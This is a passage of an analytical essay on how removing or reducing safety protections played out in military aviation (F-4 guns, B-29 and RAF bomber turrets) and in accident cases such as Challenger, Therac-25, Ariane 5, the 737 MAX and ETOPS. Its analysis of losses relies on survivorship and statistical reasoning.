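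The Air Force began hanging guns in pods under its F-4s in 1967 and sent the F-4E, which had a built-in cannon, to South-East Asia in November 1968. It shot down 137 MiGs during the war, 40 of them with 20-millimetre gunfire. The pods accounted for ten of these and the F-4E's cannon for five, while most of the rest fell to the F-105, a fighter-bomber that had always had a gun. The F-4E's total is modest, but the aircraft arrived just as the bombing of North Vietnam stopped. The totals also don't show whether knowing about the gun made any MiG pilots keep their distance.

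The Navy's kill ratio improved during the war even though its F-4s never had an internal gun, which complicates the usual lesson that the F-4 needed one. In 1969 the Navy set up the Topgun school to teach air combat to experienced crews, who then trained their squadrons. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Topgun Getting It Right* reports that when air strikes resumed in 1972, the Navy's kill ratio rose from 2.42 to 12.5 enemy aircraft for each of its own lost. The Air Force concentrated on better equipment, and its ratio stayed at about two to one.

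Training may therefore have helped more than restoring the gun, but other differences between the services could explain part of the result. Navy fighters flew more offensive missions, while Air Force fighters often had to stay close to the bombers they escorted. HistoryNet reports that 65 per cent of Air Force losses were aircraft fighting from a defensive position, compared with 20 per cent for the Navy and Marines. The Navy also had a better version of the Sidewinder. Balloons to Drones' *Making a MiG-Killer* points to new technology and intelligence from enemy signals. The Navy's ratio is also based on very few losses. If 12.5 to 1 stood for 25 victories and two losses, a third loss would lower it to about 8 to 1.

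Fino notes that the Navy's F-8 Crusader, which had four cannon, won more victories per engagement than any other American fighter. But F-8 crews also practised dogfighting regularly, so their record doesn't show how much of their success came from the guns and how much from the training.

Missiles eventually performed much as their designers had expected, but only after the Vietnam War. Wright-Patterson AFB's *Flashback air to air missile reliability problems* notes that changes made during the war brought no significant improvement. In 1972 and 1973, Sparrows still hit 11 per cent of the time and Sidewinders 19 per cent. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to CSBA, newer Sparrows hit 51 per cent of the time and newer Sidewinders 67 per cent. The Sidewinder was about 25 years late in nearly reaching the rate that early tests had predicted.

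### The B-29s over Tokyo

On the night of 9 to 10 March 1945, American B-29s dropped incendiary bombs on Tokyo. The fires killed about 100,000 people by the usual estimate, most of them civilians, and left more than a million homeless. Whether the bomber crews could safely do without their guns is a separate and much smaller question than whether anyone should have ordered the raid.

The B-29 was a heavy bomber with several remotely controlled gun turrets. It usually attacked by day from about 30,000 feet. For this raid, General Curtis LeMay sent the bombers in at night, at 5,000 to 9,000 feet, without most of their defensive guns and ammunition. He judged that Japan had few effective night fighters and that its anti-aircraft gunners would not be ready for a low attack.

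About 334 bombers took off and 14 did not return, a loss of roughly 4 per cent. Those that reached the target carried an average of about six tons of bombs, around twice the usual load on high-altitude raids. Some of the extra capacity came from leaving out guns and ammunition, and some from flying low, which saved a great deal of fuel.

LeMay relied on darkness and surprise instead of guns to guard the B-29s against fighters, and this seems to have protected them. He gave up the guns because of what he knew about the enemy. Nobody had tried B-29s without guns in a raid like this, so the raid was the test.

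The losses are still weak evidence of the guns' value. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, a count of 14 has a relative error of about 52 per cent, so the underlying loss rate could have been from about 2 to 6 per cent. Even if guns prevented a quarter of losses, the difference would not have been visible in one night. LeMay had also changed the height, the hour and the formation at the same time. Surprise helped most on the first raid, so a low loss rate then could not guarantee low losses on later raids.

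### The turrets on British night bombers

British bombers over Germany faced much stronger night defences, and the argument for removing their guns was that gunners hardly ever saw the fighters that shot their aircraft down. The physicist Freeman Dyson told the story in his essay *A Failure of Intelligence* (Dyson, 2006). He was 19 when he joined the Operational Research Section, a group of analysts at RAF Bomber Command headquarters, in July 1943.

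At one stage of the war, only about a quarter of crews survived a tour of 30 operations. If the risk was the same each time, about 4.5 per cent of crews were lost per operation (0.955³⁰ ≈ 0.25). Bomber Command told crews that their chances would improve with experience. Dyson compared experienced and inexperienced crews on the same operations and found no difference in their losses. He took this as a sign that most losses came from attacks that gave even a skilled crew no chance to escape or shoot back.

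His superior, Reuben Smeed, also interviewed evaders, the roughly 1 per cent of men shot down who made their way back to Britain. Most of them told Smeed that they had never seen a fighter and had no warning before cannon fire tore their aircraft apart.

Dyson and Smeed therefore wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber and cut the crew from seven to five. The turrets were heavy and caused drag, and Dyson recalled that the bombers would have flown 50 miles an hour faster without them. 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command*, an insider's account of the same proposal, explains that losses varied greatly from night to night, mainly according to whether German controllers managed to direct their fighters into the stream of bombers. A faster stream would have given the controllers less time to do this.

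Suppose a bomber has to cross 400 miles of defended territory. At 200 miles an hour this takes two hours, and at 250 it takes 96 minutes, a fifth less. Even without the extra speed, a crew of five instead of seven would mean 29 per cent fewer men lost for the same number of lost bombers. The loss rate would have to rise by 40 per cent before as many men were lost as with crews of seven. But any rise would put each of the five men still aboard in more danger.

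No decision was ever made on the proposal. Dyson wrote that it went against "the official mythology of the gallant gunners defending their crewmates". Basil Dickins, who ran the section, did not press it with Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command. Dyson believed Harris might have listened and thousands of men might have lived.

He may have been right, but his evidence came from bombers that had turrets. Some German night fighters had upward-firing guns, known as *Schräge Musik*, which let a pilot shoot at a bomber from below, where its crew could not see him. In an interview, Dyson said that his section learned of these guns only after the war, and that Japanese pilots had shot down B-29s in the same way. Attacks from below explain why the turrets seemed useless. But the turrets may have been working, if German pilots attacked from below partly to avoid the rear guns. With the turrets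 gone, a fighter without upward-firing guns could have attacked from behind at less risk. Nobody knows whether the bombers' extra speed would have made up for this.

Dyson had a better comparison for another safety layer, Monica, a tail radar that squealed over the intercom when another aircraft came up behind. He compared bombers with and without it only within the same aircraft type on the same night, because the Halifaxes, which carried it most often, usually had higher losses than the Lancasters and flew less dangerous operations. If 100 Lancasters attacked Berlin, 40 of them with Monica, and 10 were lost, he would expect four of the 10 to have carried Monica if it made no difference. He subtracted the expected number from the actual one and added up the results over many operations. Losses with Monica were slightly higher than expected, but chance could easily have produced a larger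 difference.

He concluded that Monica was worthless, but he also wrote that crews usually switched it off because it gave false alarms and they wanted to talk to each other. His comparison therefore measured the value of carrying the warning radar rather than the value of leaving it on. Leaving it on had its own dangers, because the Germans developed a receiver that let their fighters home in on its signals.

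### Damage on the aircraft that came back

Smeed's evaders were valuable because analysts usually heard only from crews who had returned. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, dealt with this problem in a series of memoranda in 1943. The American military could count the bullet holes in bombers that came home, but not in those that crashed. If a part rarely had holes, the enemy might rarely have hit it, or hits there might usually have been fatal. Armour belongs on the parts where hits are usually fatal, and these could be the parts with the fewest holes in returning bombers.

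Wald estimated the missing damage by assuming that an aircraft has the same chance, *q*, of surviving each hit, however many hits came before. An aircraft then survives two hits with probability *q*² and three with probability *q*³. Dividing the number of aircraft that returned with two hits by *q*² gives the total number hit twice, including those that crashed.

In Wald's illustration, 400 bombers take off and 320 return without a hit. Another 32 return with one hit, 20 with two, four with three, two with four and two with five. The remaining 20 are missing. If enemy fire brought down all of these, the enemy hit 80 bombers in total, so

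32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

This gives *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15 per cent chance of bringing the bomber down.

The same reasoning works for separate parts of the aircraft. Suppose the engines make up 25 per cent of the area exposed to fire but have only 15 per cent of the holes on returning bombers. If hits land evenly across the aircraft, the chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 15/25, or about 51 per cent. An engine hit is then more than three times as dangerous as an average one. This estimate would not hold if fighter pilots aimed at the engines, because hits would no longer land evenly.

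Reports about gunners have a similar bias. Suppose fighters attack 100 bombers. In 20 of the attacks the gunner sees the fighter, and 16 of those bombers escape. In the other 80 he sees nothing, and 30 escape. Of the 46 crews that return, 16 (35 per cent) can report that their gunner spotted the fighter in time, though gunners spotted it in only 20 per cent of the attacks. Bomber Command's faith in its gunners could therefore have come from honest reports.

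Smeed's evaders had the opposite bias. They all came from bombers that had crashed, so none could describe a night when a gunner drove off a fighter and everyone got home. In the invented example, the crews of 50 of the 54 lost bombers never saw their attacker, which would make gunners look even less useful than they were. To judge the turrets fairly, Dyson and Smeed needed to combine both groups in the right proportions, but they had very few evaders.

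### Design, tactics, training and the enemy

A better count of losses would still not separate the causes. Between 1968 and 1972, the American services changed their aircraft and missiles, their tactics, and their training, and the North Vietnamese changed how they fought. If each of these four factors could be either old or new, there are 16 possible combinations. Comparing the two periods covers only two of them, so it cannot show how much the F-4E's gun or Topgun contributed to the result.

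Comparing the Navy with the Air Force adds more combinations, but the two services flew different missions. The B-29 raid has the same problem on a smaller scale, because LeMay changed both design and tactics on the same night. At Jutland, the *Lion* comparison comes closest to holding design constant, but it depends on how quickly a few men acted after one hit.

Enemy adaptation is particularly hard to separate from the other changes because it is partly a response to them. MiG pilots used tight turns at close range because they had learned that the F-4 had no gun. A force that gives up a protection may also do well for the first few weeks, before the enemy notices and adapts, and commanders may take this as proof that the protection was unnecessary.

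Harris could have learned more by removing the turrets from half the bombers in each squadron and sending both halves to the same targets on the same nights. Both halves would have faced roughly the same weather, route and German defences, and Dyson already had the method for analysing the results. The trial could not have measured how the Germans would respond to a force with no turrets at all, because pilots who couldn't tell in the dark which bombers still had guns would have had to treat them all as armed.

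## Accident investigations: the Space Shuttle, Therac-25, Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX

Makers of spacecraft, medical machines and airliners can seldom run the kind of trial Harris could have run, in which half the fleet keeps a protection and half goes without it, so they learn mostly from accidents. Investigators can recover wreckage, read a computer's memory and question the people who approved a design. They have studied accidents involving the Space Shuttle, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25, the Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 MAX in detail.

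### The shuttle's ejection seats

NASA's Space Shuttle carried its crew in a winged orbiter, which rose on its own engines and two solid-fuel boosters that burned for about two minutes and could not be shut down once lit. On the first four flights, in 1981 and 1982, the orbiter *Columbia* carried two people, both in ejection seats. NASA then declared the shuttle operational, and the fifth flight, in November 1982, carried four people. NASA disabled the two ejection seats so that the commander and pilot could not abandon the others, The Washington Times (2003) reported. It later removed the seats, and the other orbiters never had any.

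The Presidential Commission on the *Challenger* accident gave two reasons for the decision in its 1986 report. The flight deck had room for only two ejection seats, and the seats were of little use while the boosters burned, because anyone who ejected would have been exposed to the exhaust. They gave good protection during descent, though, from about 100,000 feet (30 kilometres) to landing. The Space Review's *STS-5 and the impact of Apollo-era decision-making* adds that NASA had never tested the escape system with crash dummies.

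Protecting the whole crew would have added a lot of weight. In 1971, the manufacturer Rockwell estimated 1,760 pounds (800 kilograms) for open ejection seats and 14,000 pounds (6,400 kilograms) for a cabin that could separate from the orbiter. Later estimates for such a cabin reached 30,000 pounds. The cabin would probably have worked during launch only if the crew could first cut the boosters' thrust. NASA had dropped the idea of cutting thrust in 1973, partly because strengthening the orbiter against the resulting jolt would have added 19,600 pounds.

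NASA decided instead that design and testing would keep the boosters from failing. In September 1982, the director of its Johnson Space Center wrote that the failures a thrust cut-off would guard against were either "very remote" or structural, and that safety margins covered the structural ones. The four test flights did little to support that confidence, because by the exact equation behind the rule of three, four flights without a booster failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 per cent per flight. Crew size, weight and cost seem to have decided the matter, and the test flights mainly allowed NASA to call the shuttle "operational".

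*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that any escape system it had considered would have saved them, because the failure developed quickly and without warning. Robert Crippen, who had sat in one of the ejection seats on the first flight, told the Commission that he knew of no system that would have saved the crew. Those seats took about 15 seconds to use, including the time to recognise the danger, and could have served only two of the seven.

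A July 1986 report to NASA by Joseph Kerwin, a physician and astronaut, complicates this judgement. It found that the crew had probably survived the break-up itself and possibly lost consciousness soon afterwards. There is therefore a small chance that an escape cabin, which NASA never built, would have saved them, but almost none that two ejection seats would have helped.

### A backup seal that stopped counting as one

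Without ejection seats, crews depended entirely on the boosters, and engineers already doubted one of the boosters' backup seals. Thiokol built each booster from steel segments. At each joint, the rim of one segment fitted into a U-shaped slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings about 7 millimetres thick sealed the gap. Putty shielded them from the heat. The second O-ring was supposed to hold back the burning gas if the first failed.

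Thiokol had based the joint on the Titan III rocket's, which had only one O-ring. To fit a second, it lengthened the joint's rim, which made the rim bend more easily under pressure. Thiokol had also planned to use two different kinds of seal, which would have responded differently to assembly errors, but it switched to two of the same kind, partly to make the motor easier to assemble. Adding the second seal therefore weakened the joint a little, and making both seals the same kind gave them more causes of failure in common.

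In a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The joint opened by up to 1.3 millimetres, although they had expected the pressure to close it. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In 1979 they warned that the second O-ring could lose contact with the metal completely. Thiokol disputed their measurements. A review committee then asked NASA to burst-test a case with one O-ring removed, which would have shown how well the joint held without its backup. NASA replied in 1980 that its existing tests were enough.

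NASA graded parts by what their failure would do. In the Presidential Commission's summary, Criticality 1 meant that a part's failure could lead to the loss of the vehicle or the crew, and 1R meant the same for a part with a backup. NASA first graded the joint 1R. On 17 December 1982, five weeks after the first flight without working ejection seats, Marshall changed the grade to 1. New tests had persuaded its managers that the second O-ring might not seal once the motor passed 40 per cent of its maximum pressure.

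NASA's rules required a backup or a waiver, and headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. The official who signed it recalled thinking of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had". NASA had learned that the joint had less protection than it thought and decided to fly anyway, though it had not removed any parts. Several managers continued to believe that the second O-ring would work except in the worst combination of dimensions, and some documents still listed the joint as 1R years later.

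The Presidential Commission traced what happened next flight by flight.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First O-ring eroded by 1.3 mm | Left it out of the next flight's review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted it, because they predicted at most 2.3 mm and an O-ring had sealed with 2.4 mm missing |
| January 1985 | Soot past the first O-ring in two segment joints, heat damage to a second O-ring | Called it "not desirable but acceptable" |
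| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, first O-ring never sealed and lost 4.3 mm; second lost 0.8 mm | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The margin accepted in 1984 was about 5 per cent, and the erosion of April 1985 was nearly twice the predicted maximum. Thiokol blamed a leak check done at too low a pressure, which allowed putty to mask a faulty seal, and proposed a higher pressure. But the check itself blew holes in the putty that let hot gas through. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. NASA and Thiokol both knew that the check could cause erosion, but kept it because it proved that the O-rings were installed properly.

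Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, read the April damage as a warning. The backup seal had held in the nozzle, but he wrote in July that if the same damage occurred in a joint between segments, which opened further, success would be "a jump ball". Managers could instead find the damage reassuring, since the backup had worked when needed.

The *Challenger* records come close to containing a written risk estimate that fell after a near miss even though nobody had learned anything new. The predicted maximum O-ring erosion fell from 2.3 to 1.8 millimetres, but after a revision of the calculation. The amount that managers said an O-ring could lose and still seal rose from 2.4 to 3.2 millimetres, and they had laboratory tests to cite. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, agreed when a commissioner suggested that the standard for flying had loosened as the damage grew. The physicist Richard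 Feynman, also on the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette".

### Normalisation of deviance

Diane Vaughan studied the same records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) but judged the people in them differently. She describes a repeated sequence in which engineers found unexpected damage, reported it as a risk, analysed it, found reasons to think that the joint would still hold, and recorded the risk as acceptable. After the shuttle flew and returned, people came to expect damage of that kind. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had initially expected hot gas to touch an O-ring, but by 1985 they were arguing about how much of an O-ring it could burn away.

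In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, which called for analyses, reviews and signed waivers, and they believed the results. An operator who bridges a light curtain, by contrast, knows he is breaking a rule and will probably hide it from an inspector. Stricter punishment would have done little, because few of the engineers and managers thought they were doing anything wrong. One more signature would not have helped either if the person signing had accepted the same reasoning.

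The main rival explanation is that managers knew the danger and took the risk under pressure to keep to a launch schedule. Vaughan accepts that the pressure was real but thinks it mainly shaped what seemed reasonable. Some of the Commission's evidence fits her account poorly. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report the 1985 launch constraint to the next level of management, which apparently never heard of it. In December 1985, a Thiokol engineer asked for the erosion problem to be closed in the tracking system, though nobody had fixed it. When asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." His request looks more like ordinary compliance than a changed idea of what was safe.

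The results of earlier flights seem to have influenced the decisions to keep flying more than anything else did. Cost had mattered most in 1973, when NASA chose Thiokol even though its evaluators had ranked the company last of four on design and development. The schedule mattered throughout, but its influence is harder to see in documents that give only technical reasons.

### Therac-25 and the interlocks on the older machine

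Shuttle engineers could see the damage and argued about what it meant. Users of the Therac-20, a radiotherapy machine, had similar warnings when fuses blew, but nobody recognized them as warnings.

The Therac-20 and its successor, the Therac-25, treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. The electron beam was about 100 times as strong in X-ray mode as in electron mode. It hit a metal target to produce X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, it could severely burn the patient. The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam from starting in that state.

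The Canadian manufacturer, AECL, gave most of that work to software in the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL decided not to duplicate all the older hardware protections. A single programmer had written the software over several years, reusing parts of the programs for earlier models. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors, stating that testing on a simulator and on machines in the field had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. The company later said it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no failure had occurred in that time, the failure rate could have been as high as 1 in 900 per hour by the rule of three.

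Eleven Therac-25s went into service in the United States and Canada. A normal treatment was about 200 rads, but six patients are known to have received massive overdoses.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer |
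| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died after three months |

In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e". The software could miss a correction made during the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets. The screen showed electron treatment, but the beam was still set for X-rays. The machine then stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and reported an underdose, so in the first of the two accidents the operator pressed a key to proceed. Operators were used to such stops. A therapist at another clinic counted as many as 40 on some days, and none had seemed to hurt anyone.

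Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. When a physicist in Chicago heard about it, he tried the same thing on a Therac-20. His machine had been blowing fuses and tripping breakers whenever new students used it, sometimes three times a week. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription triggered the same software fault, and the protective circuits then kept the beam off. The blown fuses were in effect a record of those circuits activating, but nobody had recognized this.

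The Therac-25 accidents never had an official investigation, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so there is little evidence of why AECL removed the hardware interlocks. Leveson and Turner suggest that companies were dropping such interlocks either to save money or because they trusted software more, but do not establish which applied to AECL. Nor does the evidence show that AECL examined the Therac-20's clean record and removed the interlocks because of it; its quality assurance manager did not even know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines.

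After the Hamilton overdose, AECL first blamed the hardware, specifically a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It claimed that its repair made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, and the Yakima hospital cited that figure when it explained why it had not suspected the machine that December. Leveson and Turner argue against blaming any single fault, and the last overdose supports them, because fixing the Tyler error would not have prevented it. A one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable. An independent interlock would probably have kept both errors from causing overdoses. AECL added hardware safeguards after the 1987 recall.

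### Ariane 5 and the flight path nobody tested

Coding errors like those in the Therac-25 rarely cause computer-related accidents. According to Leveson and Turner, most of these accidents happen because the requirements left something out, such as the conditions in which the software would run. The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 failed for this reason on 4 June 1996.

The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measured its position and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside as a backup, with identical hardware and software. The design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, a reliable older rocket. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the failure in this order:

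1. About 37 seconds into the flight, each unit tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large.
2. The software treated this as a fault and shut its own unit down, as the specification required. The backup stopped first and the active unit up to 72 milliseconds later.
3. The main computer read the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.
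4. The rocket turned sharply, began to break up and destroyed itself.

Engineers had seen that such a conversion could fail and had identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80 per cent of its capacity and reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large margin. That seems to have been true of Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and the project partners had agreed to leave its flight path out of the unit's specification.

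The calculation that failed helped to align the unit before launch and was not needed in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they preferred not to change software that worked. Their caution about removing it therefore contributed to the accident as much as the missing protection did.

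The backup did not help because the designers had assumed that faults would be random hardware failures, which rarely strike two units at once. Shutting down the affected unit and switching to the other is sensible for a random fault, but here the same design error triggered the shutdown rule in both units within a tenth of a second, although their hardware was working. The rule was itself a safety measure, and the Board called it the decision that "finally proved fatal". The Board suggested that the units could have gone on sending their best estimates.

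A ground test with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the problem. The project had planned to include the real units in its full-flight simulations but decided in 1992 to replace them with software models. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted that the reasons for the change were technically valid, but criticised the assumption that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

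In a 1997 paper, the computer scientist Gérard Le Lann disputed the emphasis on software. He argued that the programmers had built what their customers specified, and that the errors lay in system engineering, in capturing the requirements and sizing the parts for the new rocket. The Board itself reported that Ariane 5's flight path was missing from the requirements, which largely supports him, so the disagreement is more about who should have caught the error than about what happened. The decision to leave some variables unprotected relied mostly on Ariane 4's record, which was long and genuine but covered a different flight path. Engineers had to choose which variables to protect because computing capacity was limited.

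### The 737 MAX and the condition Boeing dropped

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's A320. The MAX's larger engines sat higher and further forward than those on earlier 737s. In some steep, fast turns, this made the nose too easy to pull up. American rules require the force needed to pull the nose up to increase steadily as an aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

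The first version of MCAS activated only when a vane on the fuselage showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and an accelerometer showed the high g-force of a hard turn. A faulty vane could not set it off in ordinary flight, because the g-force would be too low. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that this version could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

In flight tests in early 2016, pilots found that the aircraft's pitch also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. The tail has less effect at low speed, so engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. They also dropped the g-force condition, because an aircraft can stall at low speed without a hard turn, and the condition would then have kept MCAS from acting. Each change made sense for the new task, but together they made MCAS more powerful and let a single vane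 trigger it. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS read only one on each flight.

Invented figures illustrate how much protection the g-force condition gave. Suppose a vane gives a false high reading once in a million flying hours, and an airliner spends one minute in 10,000 turning hard enough to meet the condition. If the two are independent, MCAS would act wrongly about once in 10 billion hours with the condition and once in a million without it.

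Boeing relied on the pilots instead, much as Uber relied on the person behind the wheel of the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail within seconds and follow an existing procedure, so it classed a false activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, a category that allowed a single sensor. The American accident investigators, the NTSB, found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without reproducing the sensor failure that could cause the movement, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. Boeing also asked the regulator, the FAA, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed when some of its staff knew only about the weaker version.

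The first failure in service was a near miss. On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a vane that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew, with another pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail. They landed safely, but their written report left out the nose-down movements and their use of the cut-off switches. The following morning, a different crew faced the same fault and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

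The FAA then warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its life. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX received false readings from one vane soon after take-off. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew switched off the electric motor but could not move the tail by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

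KNKT, Indonesia's transport-safety committee, listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including reliance on one sensor, assumptions about pilots, a badly calibrated vane and an incomplete report from the previous flight. Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, attributed the second crash to MCAS and the false readings to an electrical fault. The NTSB objected that a bird had probably struck the vane and that the report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. Critics of the pilots have a point, since one crew had survived the same fault, but that crew had an extra person to help. A design that works only if pilots diagnose an undocumented function in seconds will fail for some of them.

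A US House committee's report of September 2020 emphasized commercial pressure most. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. The committee also published a 2015 email in which a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane. Boeing enlarged MCAS because of tests of how the aircraft handled, which didn't examine what a broken vane would do. Cost and schedule explain better than those tests why Boeing didn't revisit the single sensor afterwards. Its eventual fix compared readings from both vanes, let MCAS act only once per event and limited how far it could move the tail.

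### Hindsight and missing comparisons

The evidence for how these accidents happened is very strong. The Ariane investigators recovered both inertial units from a swamp, read the error stored in their memory and reproduced the failure in simulation. Hager could make the Therac-25 malfunction by typing fast enough. Neither finding depends on how often such failures occur.

Judgements about what people should have known are less reliable, because investigators already know which warning mattered. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, managers and engineers compared O-ring damage with temperature, but only for flights that had damage, and saw no pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. All four earlier launches with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. *Challenger*'s joint was at 31°F (−1°C). If temperature made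 no difference, the chance that the four coldest earlier flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

That comparison counts only the joints between segments, where *Challenger*'s booster failed. The Commission's list of damage also covers other joints, including those at the nozzle. With those included, 10 of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters were recovered had some damage too, and chance would produce a pattern like that about one time in nine. An analyst in January 1986 who didn't know which joint was about to fail might reasonably have pooled them all. Better use of the flight records would therefore have strengthened the case for delay, but less decisively than the Commission's graph suggests. Thiokol did have other evidence of the danger from its tests of the previous year. When engineers compressed an O-ring and then moved the metal away, the rubber kept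 contact at 100°F (38°C), but at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

Investigators also lack a comparison group of similar decisions that caused no accident. The O-ring waiver looks more reckless alone than it does among the shuttle's other waivers. Every part that failed the fail-safe rule needed one to fly, and most of those parts never caused an accident. Of the three variables that Ariane's engineers left unprotected, only one overflowed. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first accident there. None of this excuses the decisions, since people can take a bad risk many times without an accident.

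## Reductions under regulation: twin-engine airliners, reactor leak tests and cockpit crews

Some reductions have a record that includes the successes, because a regulator approved them in stages and tracked the results. Twin-engine airliners are the best-documented example. American rules used to keep them within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, so the longest ocean routes were flown by aircraft with three or four engines. Since 1985, regulators have let twins fly much further from an airport under a programme called ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

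### How twins got permission to fly further out

ETOPS approvals set a maximum diversion time, the longest an aircraft may need to reach a suitable airport on one engine. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives the history.

| Year | Longest diversion time | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes | Caribbean only |
| 1985 | 120 minutes, or 138 in some cases | FAA approves both the aircraft type and the airline |
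| 1988 | 180 minutes | At most 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
| 2000 | 207 minutes | North Pacific only, when airports within 180 minutes are unavailable |
| 2007 | 240 minutes and beyond | At most 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours; certain regions only |

The 1985 approvals had no numerical limit on engine shutdowns. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), officials looked for the causes of engine problems in service and required manufacturers and airlines to fix them. In 1988 the FAA added limits, which became stricter as the permitted distance grew. For flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, the limit was 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, provided that planned repairs would bring the rate down to 0.02.

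Under the FAA's *Appendix K*, an aircraft type normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval. An engine at the limit of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have 12 or 13 shutdowns in that time, enough to estimate the rate to within about 55 per cent. Failures of both engines are so rare that the same hours would provide almost no information about their rate. An airline also needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120-minute routes, and a year on those before flying 180-minute ones.

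Manufacturers of new aircraft can use tests in place of the service record. They must show that they have removed design flaws found in earlier aircraft, test the aircraft and its maintenance procedures, and track problems once it enters service. In May 1994, the FAA set special conditions for the Boeing 777, the first aircraft to use this method.

ETOPS also added protections. A twin must have at least three independent electrical generators. If it needs its auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies power, the unit must be able to start after hours in the cold at high altitude. Cargo fire suppression must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. Airlines must monitor engine condition and oil consumption, do a special check before departure, and carry enough fuel to divert after a loss of cabin pressure.

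### The chance of losing both engines

The two-layer calculation used earlier for backups also works for engines. Let λ be the chance that an engine shuts down in any hour, *T* the length of the flight in hours, and *D* the longest diversion in hours. Either engine can fail first, with a chance of about 2λ*T*. The other must then fail before landing, with a chance of at most λ*D*. So

chance of losing both engines ≈ 2λ²*TD*

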